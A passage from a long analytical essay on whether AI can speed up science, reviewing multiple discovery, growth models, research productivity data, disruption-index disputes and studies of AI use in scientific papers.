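Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery, in which people independently discover the same thing, is the normal pattern in science. He thought many apparent exceptions were cases in which others stopped work after somebody else published. The pattern also held for great scientists such as Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 were made by two people or groups and 51 by three.

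In plate tectonics, Lawrence Morley independently explained the magnetic stripes on the seafloor at about the same time as Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, but two journals rejected his paper. General relativity is a weaker example of independent discovery, because the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at very similar equations in November 1915 only after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem.

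If preconditions are the main limit on discoveries, adding researchers will produce a lot of duplication. Merton's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that each of many researchers has the same small chance of making any discovery whose preconditions exist. The number of people who make it then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the average number of discoverers per discovery is μ, there should be μ/3 triplets for every doublet. Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply that μ is about 0.85.

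| Researchers | Average number of discoverers | Nobody makes the discovery | One does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.85 | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Twice as many | 1.7 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Ten times as many | 8.5 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Twice as many researchers would make about 1.4 times as many discoveries in the same period, and ten times as many researchers would make only about 1.7 times as many. Further discoveries would have to wait for new preconditions. Some of those would come sooner, because each discovery can prepare the next, but others depend on instruments that someone must first build.

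The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has used chance models of this kind to argue that multiples don't prove inevitability. On these figures, people miss 43 percent of the discoveries they could make. The simple version fits imperfectly. It predicts less than one case with six discoverers, but Merton counted eight, so some discoveries must be much easier to reach than others. If a foundational advance has an average of only 0.05 discoverers, ten times as many researchers would raise the chance that somebody makes it from about 5 percent to 39 percent. More researchers might therefore help most with the hardest ideas, provided they think independently, which copies of one AI model may not do.

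The lists are also biased. Historians collect coincidences because they are striking, and nobody has a matching list of discoveries that only one person could have made. Two people on a list may also have found rather different things that later scientists treated as the same discovery.

### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the academic life sciences. From a group of 12,935 elite scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

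The study used an algorithm that compares the topics of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which the scientists who died had recently worked. It matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died, and compared how publishing changed in both groups. Before the deaths, publishing followed similar trends in the two groups.

After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. For papers that ended up in the most-cited 1 percent, the rise was about 38 percent. Within five years, newcomers had fully made up for the collaborators' lost output. Most of these newcomers came from other subfields. They worked on the main questions in the dead scientist's subfield, but brought in newer ideas and mostly did not cite the scientist's work.

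Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Few of the 452 stars seem to have been in a position to block rivals themselves, since only three had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health and only three had edited journals. After a star died, outsiders' papers increased by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by about 4 percent in the subfields of the others. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the star's collaborators held influential positions, though much of that evidence is statistically weak.

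So people can limit a field's progress even when nobody lacks data or ideas. But the limit seems to affect the direction of research more than the amount. The newcomers did not publish more overall, since their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. They also did not overturn their new subfields. Azoulay and colleagues describe many small revolutions that did not displace earlier approaches. They also report that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept true paradigm changes.

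An AI system wouldn't hesitate to contradict a famous professor out of concern for its career. The people who decide whether to fund, test or publish its idea might still hesitate for that reason, and they could rely more on reputation if they have more proposals to judge.

### Tools that helped to make better tools

Several earlier technologies had a feedback loop like the one people now expect from AI.

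Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine. Cheaper coal made it worthwhile to run more engines, and engines blew air into the furnaces that made iron. In the 1770s John Wilkinson's boring machine gave James Watt cylinders accurate enough for his better engine, and Watt's engines then powered ironworks like Wilkinson's. Early engines turned less than 1 percent of the heat in coal into work. Three centuries later, the best steam power plants convert nearly half, and at most about another factor of two is physically possible. This feedback loop between coal, iron and engines helped move Britain to faster growth, but it did not keep raising the growth rate, and later growth came largely from other technologies.

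Machine tools had an even more direct loop, because a lathe can make parts for a better lathe. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut very regular screws, which could be used in new lathes to cut even more regular ones. Within about fifty years the best workshops could detect differences of a millionth of an inch. Interchangeable parts and mass production depended on this precision. The loop weakened once the tools were more accurate than most products required, since customers gained little from further improvements.

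Computers have helped engineers design chips since the 1960s, and nobody could now lay out a modern chip by hand. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a roughly constant rate that took more and more researchers to sustain. Processor clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. Better design software could not remove that limit, though engineers partly got around it by putting several processors on one chip.

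Progress in DNA sequencing accelerated for a while. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $10 million in 2007. New methods then cut it nearly a thousandfold in four years. After 2011 it fell much more slowly, to a little over $1,000 by 2016. Knowing more genomes helps only a little with building a better sequencing machine, so the feedback loop was weak. The acceleration came from the new methods and faded once engineers had achieved most of the savings those methods allowed. Biologists also found that reading a genome had become much easier than working out what it means.

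Each of these tools improved a technology, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, but none kept speeding up its own improvement for long. Steam engines reached a physical limit, there was too little demand for more precise machine tools, and improving chips took ever more people and money. People still had to design each improvement, as with Yudkowsky's computer mouse, whereas AI might do that work itself.

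### Electric motors and the organisation of work

A working new tool can also take decades to raise productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes this delay with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply over the next decade.

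Steam-powered factories had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine, using one large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Many companies waited to make this change until their old factories had worn out.

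David was writing about computers, which at the time seemed to have done little for productivity. A laboratory that uses AI only to write its papers may be at the same stage as a factory with one large motor. The gains from running experiments in a new way could be much larger, but they would require new buildings, rules and training. A company that does AI research entirely on computers has less to rebuild, which is one reason to expect a speed-up there first.

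### Why useful knowledge kept growing

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has tried to explain why the Industrial Revolution continued when earlier bursts of invention had faded. He distinguishes knowledge of why something works from knowledge of how to do it. A craftsman who knows only that a recipe works has little basis for improving it. In eighteenth-century Europe, scientific societies, encyclopedias and letter-writing brought together people with each kind of knowledge, a development Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. Theory then improved techniques, and problems with those techniques gave theorists new questions.

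The standard example of exchange between engineering and science is Watt's friendship with the chemist Joseph Black, who discovered latent heat, the heat water absorbs when it turns to steam. cpwalker writes that Watt's trouble with wasted steam directed Black's attention to the subject. The dates don't support this very well, because Black had worked out latent heat by about 1762 and Watt began his experiments on steam a year or two later. A more recent case shows more clearly how engineering problems can advance theory. In 2020 Toyota engineers found that a solid material in their experimental batteries was cracking in a way no existing model predicted. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, which gave the engineers better design rules.

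AI makes it far easier for engineers to find out what scientists know. cpwalker argues that it does much less to help scientists learn from what engineers find. Companies often keep failed experiments secret, and a person who relies on an automated tool may be unable to tell a real anomaly from a software error. If Mokyr is right that knowledge must flow in both directions, AI could speed up the use of existing knowledge for some years without producing many foundational advances.

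### Growth over thousands of years

The longest records of technological progress are estimates of population and economic output. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains them with two assumptions. Every person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology also led to more people instead of richer ones. If *p* is population and *c* is a constant, then

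growth rate of p = c × p

Twice as many people should therefore mean a population that grows twice as fast.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Population growth sped up over the long run. Kremer also found that, among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change. But growth did not always speed up in proportion to population. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, the population grew 34-fold while its growth rate less than doubled. The pattern of larger populations growing faster ended in the 1960s. Kremer's extended model allows for this because in it richer parents have fewer children, so at high incomes better technology no longer leads to more inventors.

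Robin Hanson sees economic growth as speeding up in steps instead of along a smooth curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it should eventually double every 6.3 years in the industrial period. If a fourth period brought a similar jump in speed, the economy would double about every two weeks. The December 2000 version (Hanson, 2000) is more cautious, saying that the data "weakly" suggest such a change within a century.

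Hanson's model has not done well so far. It put the midpoint of the shift to industrial growth at 2020, when growth should have been rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years. But world output took 19 years to double after 2000, slower than the roughly 15 years Hanson gave as the rate at the time. The model also rests on a very small sample of three periods. His most interesting observation for science is that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He tentatively suggests that industrial growth was different because specialists exchanged written knowledge.

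*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses a model with random shocks to fit world output since 10,000 BC. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46 percent faster. He doesn't take literally the model's prediction that output will become infinite, in a median year of 2047. An earlier model of the same type, from 1960, predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, and population growth has since slowed to about 1 percent a year. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than its recent history suggests, and that it could speed up a great deal or collapse.

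The main weakness in the case for a long acceleration in growth is the data. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found very little support for such a trend. Most premodern figures are extremely unreliable, and a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. A comment on the post replies that any positive effect of size on the growth rate makes growth accelerate, even if the rate doesn't rise in exact proportion to size as it does in Kremer's model. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't make the premodern figures more reliable.

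The modern data are much better and show no acceleration. In the February 2026 slides for his talk, Jones shows that average income in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year since 1880. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the trend. Jones suggests that they may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might do the same.

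Productivity may not sustain even a steady percentage growth rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth is 2 percent at first and only 1 percent once it reaches 200. The yearly gain rose to a new level around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. This pattern fits a series of one-off speed-ups, in which rare events raise the pace of progress but progress does not speed itself up between them.

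None of these records tests self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, because population, education and research budgets all grew as well.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Averages for a whole economy could hide jumps in particular technologies. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the length of bridges. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

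Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of these jumps depended on poor data or on how one draws the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in message speed. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in trends generally.

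A jump in the level of a technology sometimes, but not always, changes its later pace. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new material raised it by 140 years' worth of progress at that rate. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year. After the printing press was introduced, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Both changes look like one-time increases in the pace of progress.

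Someone who watches only benchmark scores or output figures could also overlook a foundational advance. AlexNet, a 2012 system, persuaded much of the field of image recognition to switch to neural networks, and its method changed what researchers worked on for the next decade. Yet its error rate was roughly in line with the short earlier trend, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

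### How far famous cases can be trusted

A few cases can refute a sweeping claim. General relativity shows that a lack of new data isn't always the limit on progress, because the theory came before most of the evidence for it. The gravitational-wave detectors show that intelligence isn't always the limit either. But six cases aren't enough to show how often each kind of delay occurs. Including more theoretical physics would make concepts look like the main limit, while including more medicine would do the same for trials and instruments.

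The people in these cases were also few and expensive to train. No field in history has suddenly had a thousand times as many capable researchers, so there is no direct historical evidence of how much faster the concepts would have come with that many people.

The famous cases are biased in another way, because people remember the bold ideas that worked. Le Verrier's hidden planet was a reasonable proposal, and so was the theory that continents moved apart because the Earth was expanding, which some geologists still defended in the 1960s. A fairer sample would include all the hypotheses scientists took seriously at some date, such as 1900, and follow each one until somebody confirmed or refuted it. That sample would probably give more weight to testing than the famous cases do, because the wrong ideas also took up time and instruments.

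## What publication and productivity data show

Research statistics count ordinary work as well as successes, so they avoid the bias of looking only at famous cases. They show that research effort grew much faster than its results for decades before AI came into wide use. Researchers disagree about how large the gap is and what causes it.

### Research productivity before AI

The best-known estimate of research productivity comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published in 2020. They divided a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it reflects spending on equipment as well as staff.

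Computer chips are the clearest case in the study by Bloom and colleagues, because progress is easy to measure. By the time of the study, keeping up the two-year doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 18. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in efforts to raise crop yields and life expectancy.

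The blog post *Ideas are getting harder to find* reports that across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 13 years. The growth rate is effort times productivity, so these figures imply that growth slowed to a little over half its earlier rate and would have nearly stopped without the increase in research effort.

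Part of the 41-fold fall may come from measuring progress in percentages. If technology gains equal amounts each year, as Philippon found, its percentage growth shrinks over time. If the level of technology tripled over the period, measuring absolute gains instead would reduce the fall to about 14-fold, which is still very large.

If research productivity keeps falling by 5.1 percent a year, a one-time tripling of research effort would offset the decline for about 21 years. AI effort that keeps growing could offset it for longer. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, which would far outweigh a 5 percent decline if the computers could do the same work as the researchers.

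### Explanations for the fall, and what AI could relieve

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because people have repeatedly declared a field finished just before a revolution in it, as with physics in the 1890s, and because new fields such as genetics and computer science bring new easy problems. This is a fair objection to studies of a single technology, since tracking only chips or maize misses new fields. It is weaker against the figure for the whole economy, which fell even though it includes new industries.

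If the remaining ideas are harder, AI can add effort but can't make them easier. It would help more by opening new fields, but that would take foundational advances, and whether AI can speed those up is in question.

Another explanation is the burden of knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), who also built the 2025 model of a single laboratory, argued that researchers respond to it by studying for longer or specialising, and that specialists then need larger teams to cover the same ground. In data on inventors, he found that they were making their first invention later, working in narrower areas and relying more on teamwork.

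AI could relieve this burden more directly than it could address any other cause of the slowdown. Besides the quicker reading that Smith describes, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, expect that it could let smaller teams do work that once needed large ones. But the benefit depends a lot on how people use it. The paper describes two experiments in which students learned to program. Students who had a language model write their solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. A researcher who uses AI to skip the learning may also be unable to tell when the model is wrong.

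A third possibility is that the average researcher has become less able as the research workforce has grown. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated this effect in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* by using earnings data to fit a model of who goes into research. The 37 to 53 percent fall in ability that Smith cites comes from their paper.

A fall of that size would make each researcher 1.6 to 2.1 times less productive. This figure and the 41-fold decline come from different models, so one can't be divided by the other, but most of the decline still appears to need another explanation. Ekerdt and Wu add that the effect lasts only while research takes a growing share of the workforce. Some of the slowdown might therefore fade without help from AI. Copying AI researchers, as Smith proposes, could end it sooner.

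### Patents and the growth of firms

All these explanations assume that ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues relate research effort directly to growth, without measuring ideas separately. Fort and colleagues use 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms to study how research effort leads to ideas and, separately, how ideas lead to growth.

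Research appears to produce ideas at least as effectively as before. Patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and the elasticity of patents with respect to research has stayed flat or risen. The link between faster growth in a firm's patenting and faster growth in its labour productivity has also been fairly steady. But firms' growth has declined once Fort and colleagues account for patents. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

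*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the cure for slow growth is more and better researchers, which AI could supply. But if the problem comes after research, in whatever stops firms from growing, a large supply of AI researchers would mostly produce more patents.

The weakness of this evidence is that it uses patents to count ideas. Firms may patent smaller inventions than they used to, or file more patents to keep competitors away, so patents per dollar could rise while ideas per dollar fell. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, because worthless patents should have weakened it. These data are little help in judging foundational science either way, since much of the knowledge that changes a field, such as Maxwell's equations, is never patented.

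### Papers that displace earlier work

Citations offer a way to look at science itself. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the disruption index, or CD index, which compares three groups of papers published in the five years after the one under study:

- *F* papers cite it but none of the works in its reference list.
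- *B* papers cite both it and at least one of those works.
- *R* papers cite at least one of those works but not the paper itself.

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only its sources, the new work's disruption index is 0.4. A score of 1 means that every later paper cites the new work without its sources, and a score of −1 means that every later paper cites them together. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent. But the number of highly disruptive papers held roughly steady, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew. This is less alarming than the headlines suggested, although a far larger research workforce was producing no more breakthroughs than a smaller one had.

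Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that the decline is mostly a database error. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and the index is exactly 1 once anyone cites the paper. A bug in plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the histograms in the *Nature* study, but they remained in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents.

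In a second database, 97 percent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 of them did cite earlier work. They concluded that the curve falls because database records improved over time.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics' data were much worse than their own. About a fifth of the sample that Holst and colleagues used was not research, including obituaries, editorials, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database the original study used, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there.

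Park and colleagues then repeated the analysis without papers that had no references, to address their critics' objection. The average paper still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They compared the size of this drop with other changes in science over the same period.

| Change, 1945–2010 | Percentile points |
|---|---|
| Larger teams | 28.0 |
| Lower disruption | 15.5 |
| More women on teams | 13.6 |
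| Older references | 13.2 |
| More international teams | 7.1 |

They also ran the regression Holst and colleagues had designed, which corrects for papers without references. The index fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel Prize-winning paper (0.131). They object to removing all papers without references, because some foundational works really did cite nothing, including the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement.

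The reply makes a good case that some decline is real, but a drop of 15.5 percentile points is more modest than one of over 90 percent. Reference lists have also grown longer, which can sharply lower the score even if nobody's ideas have changed. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 5 percent chance of also citing each work on its list. With 10 references, about 60 percent of the citing papers would cite none of them. With 40 references, only 13 percent would. To allow for this, Park and colleagues compared each paper with itself in simulated networks that shuffle the citations at random but keep the length of every list. Actual scores still fell relative to the simulated ones, though Holst and colleagues also dispute how to read that comparison.

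Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that report declining disruption, some using measures that aren't based on citations. Several other studies find that disruption has increased in young or fast-moving fields, such as AI and fetal surgery. This pattern fits the idea that fields become less disruptive as they age, and it would be odd if faulty records explained the whole decline.

The index has a more basic flaw as a way to judge AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it does not count AlphaFold, probably the best-known scientific result of AI so far, as disruptive. Biologists who use AlphaFold still cite earlier work on protein structure, as they should.

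### Crowded fields

Publishing more papers may hold back new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to already famous papers, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were also less likely to ever join that list.

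Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. Scientists who can read only a small part of what appears will fall back on the works everyone knows, and authors have to connect their ideas to those works to get noticed. A large volume of new papers then helps keep the existing canon in place. Another possible explanation is that large fields tend to be mature, with well-tested foundations that deserve their citations. The data fit both explanations, but the first has a worrying implication for AI: making papers easier to produce could slow the replacement of old ideas.

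### Scientists who use AI as a research method

The largest study of AI in science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

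Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who don't, and junior ones lead their first project 1.37 years earlier. Teams that use AI are also 19 percent smaller, mainly because they include fewer junior scientists. Smaller teams fit the idea that AI lightens the burden of knowledge, but they may also mean that fewer people get trained.

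Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

The comparison does not fully support the claim in the study's abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics science covers. AI papers cluster more closely than other papers, but they are a small part of the total, so science as a whole may still cover as wide a range of topics as before. The clustering is probably due to the availability of data, since AI use was greatest on topics with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to how popular or well funded a topic had been.

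The difference in follow-up work is larger. Papers that cite the same AI paper are 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds," in which many groups work on a popular problem without building on each other's work, and some produce nearly identical papers. But the papers that cite a given AI paper also cover about 3 percent more ground than those that cite a given non-AI paper, so an AI result does not seem to narrow the work of the people who use it.

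Selection bias is a serious problem for estimates of the individual gains. If a random 0.75 percent of papers used AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of having written at least one of them, while a scientist with five papers would have a chance of under 4 percent. Prolific scientists would therefore be more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues removed some of this bias by comparing scientists who had similar early careers, and still found an advantage, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

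Most of the data also describe an older kind of AI. Only the last three years come after the release of ChatGPT, and Hao and colleagues treat their results for those years as preliminary. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that long predate language models, are among the most common methods in the whole sample. The narrowing may therefore mainly reflect what happens when scientists get better tools for analysing large datasets. An AI agent that can plan an experiment might not need as much data, or it might show the same bias toward well-documented problems.

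Even past data don't settle whether AI narrows science. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers which adopt AI score higher on novelty, both in how they combine earlier work and in what they study, and on short-term and long-term citations. The results depend heavily on how scientists use AI, and work that adapts AI to a field's concepts does especially well on new objects of study and on citations. AI could still be narrowing science, since each AI paper might be unusual compared with earlier work while all of them move towards the same few areas. The study also measures associations, so the higher scores may reflect more original scientists being quicker to try AI.

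### Manuscripts written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied AI as a writing tool using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word choice in the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first preprint whose abstract resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

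| Archive | Preprints | Rise in output after adoption | Rise for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 1.2 million | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 221,000 | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 676,000 | 59.8% | 88.9% |

The gain was smaller for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, between 23.7 and 46.2 percent. This suggests that the models mostly saved people the effort of writing in English. That is a benefit, and fairer to scientists who had to write in a foreign language, but difficulty with writing seldom kept them from making a foundational advance.

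The models also changed how a paper's prose relates to its quality. More complex writing went along with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for papers written with it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers of papers therefore face the same problem as reviewers of grant applications. Relying on the author's reputation instead would hurt the outsiders who gained most from the tools.

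Whether science gained from the additional manuscripts depends on how many contained something new. If output rises by 50% while the share of papers with a new result drops by a third, the number of new results stays the same and reviewers have 50% more to read. The study doesn't measure that share. Journal acceptance is at best a rough stand-in, and preprints from 2024 had only a few months to be accepted.

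One result goes against the worry about crowded fields. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3 percent more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened slightly newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models changed what they cited in a similar way, with references 0.38 years younger on average. These shifts are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if AI search only reinforced the canon.

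Comparing adopters with non-adopters reduces selection bias by removing fixed differences between people, but it can't remove the effect of timing. Scientists may start using AI because they are entering a productive period, and they are counted as adopters only when they post a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a cause. All their data predate the reasoning models released from late 2024 onwards and the agents that now write code and run analyses. The researchers expect later systems to have much larger effects.

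### Concentration in computer science

A feedback loop should appear first in AI research itself, so a slowdown in that field's supply of ideas would matter a great deal. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that such a slowdown is under way. They examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and found that attention narrowed sharply after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced.

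The Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality, was used to measure how unevenly attention is spread across research keywords. It is zero if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches one if a few get nearly all of it. It had stayed flat for decades, through the rise of the Web and smartphones, and then climbed from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 to over 55 percent. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

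Of the 918,862 times a researcher changed subfield, 54 percent were moves into AI. That share is less dramatic than it sounds, because a subfield that gained exactly as many people as it lost could still receive half of all moves. But Lu and colleagues find that AI gained more people than it lost every year, and that those who moved were typically in mid-career and established in the field they left.

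For their central claim, Lu and colleagues treat every noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea becomes active when at least ten papers use the noun in each of two successive years, and it "dies" after three years below that level. After AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, the number of active ideas rose along an S-shaped curve towards a higher ceiling. It then fell below that ceiling, slightly in AlexNet's case and severely in the transformer's. The same pattern appears in structural biology after AlphaFold and after cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging method. Lu and colleagues conclude that a bigger breakthrough draws in more of the field and so uses up the variety that the next breakthrough would have to come from.

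None of the growth models described earlier includes this mechanism. In those models, ideas get harder to find as people learn more, whether or not everyone is searching in the same place. If Lu and colleagues are right, the loop in AI research could weaken just after each success.

The evidence for it is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Nouns are a poor measure of ideas because a product name can count as a new idea, while a deep change in the meaning of an old word (such as "field" in Maxwell's physics) isn't counted. The data cover only three cycles, and Lu and colleagues say the one since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. The newest ideas can't enter the count until a second year of papers exists, which lowers the end of the curve.

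Progress in AI also did not slow while the field's vocabulary narrowed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year, and most of the well-known gains in AI's capabilities came after 2017. Concentrating on one very good idea may have been efficient, as in Kuhn's normal science, because it let the field make full use of that idea. Lu and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they worry about what will remain when the idea stops producing advances. Nobody can test that until it happens.

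James Evans is an author of this paper, as well as of the *Nature* study and the work on crowded fields. The three studies use different data and methods, but their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three separate research groups would be.

### The gap between production and progress

Narayanan and Kapoor combine much of this evidence into one argument. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any measure they can find, was constant or slowing. They call this the production-progress paradox. Besides the studies by Park and Bloom and their colleagues, they rely on several smaller pieces of evidence:

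- When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the later ones seemed about as important as the earlier ones, despite the enormous growth in funding.
- In 1970, 90 percent of the discoveries behind that year's Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the share was 50 percent. Either there were fewer great discoveries or committees took longer to recognise them.
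- The variety of phrases in the titles of papers grew until the early 2000s and has since stagnated.

Some researchers suspect that the overproduction of papers is itself a cause of the slowdown. Universities reward what they can count, so scientists write more papers and avoid risky projects that might yield only one after years of work. The physicist Peter Higgs said he would not have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. Chu and Evans describe how the volume of papers makes it harder for a new idea to get attention.

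On this account, AI would make matters worse because it mainly speeds up production. It would also spread errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. They cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. Castellacci and colleagues describe an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, ten times the rate in 2023.

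Their deeper concern is that AI might improve predictions without improving understanding, so that wrong theories survive in every field because their predictions are good enough. They compare this to astronomers who believed that the sun goes round the earth, who could predict the planets very well and could always improve the fit by adding another small circle to an orbit. They also cite an experiment in which an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted them accurately without learning the law of gravity.

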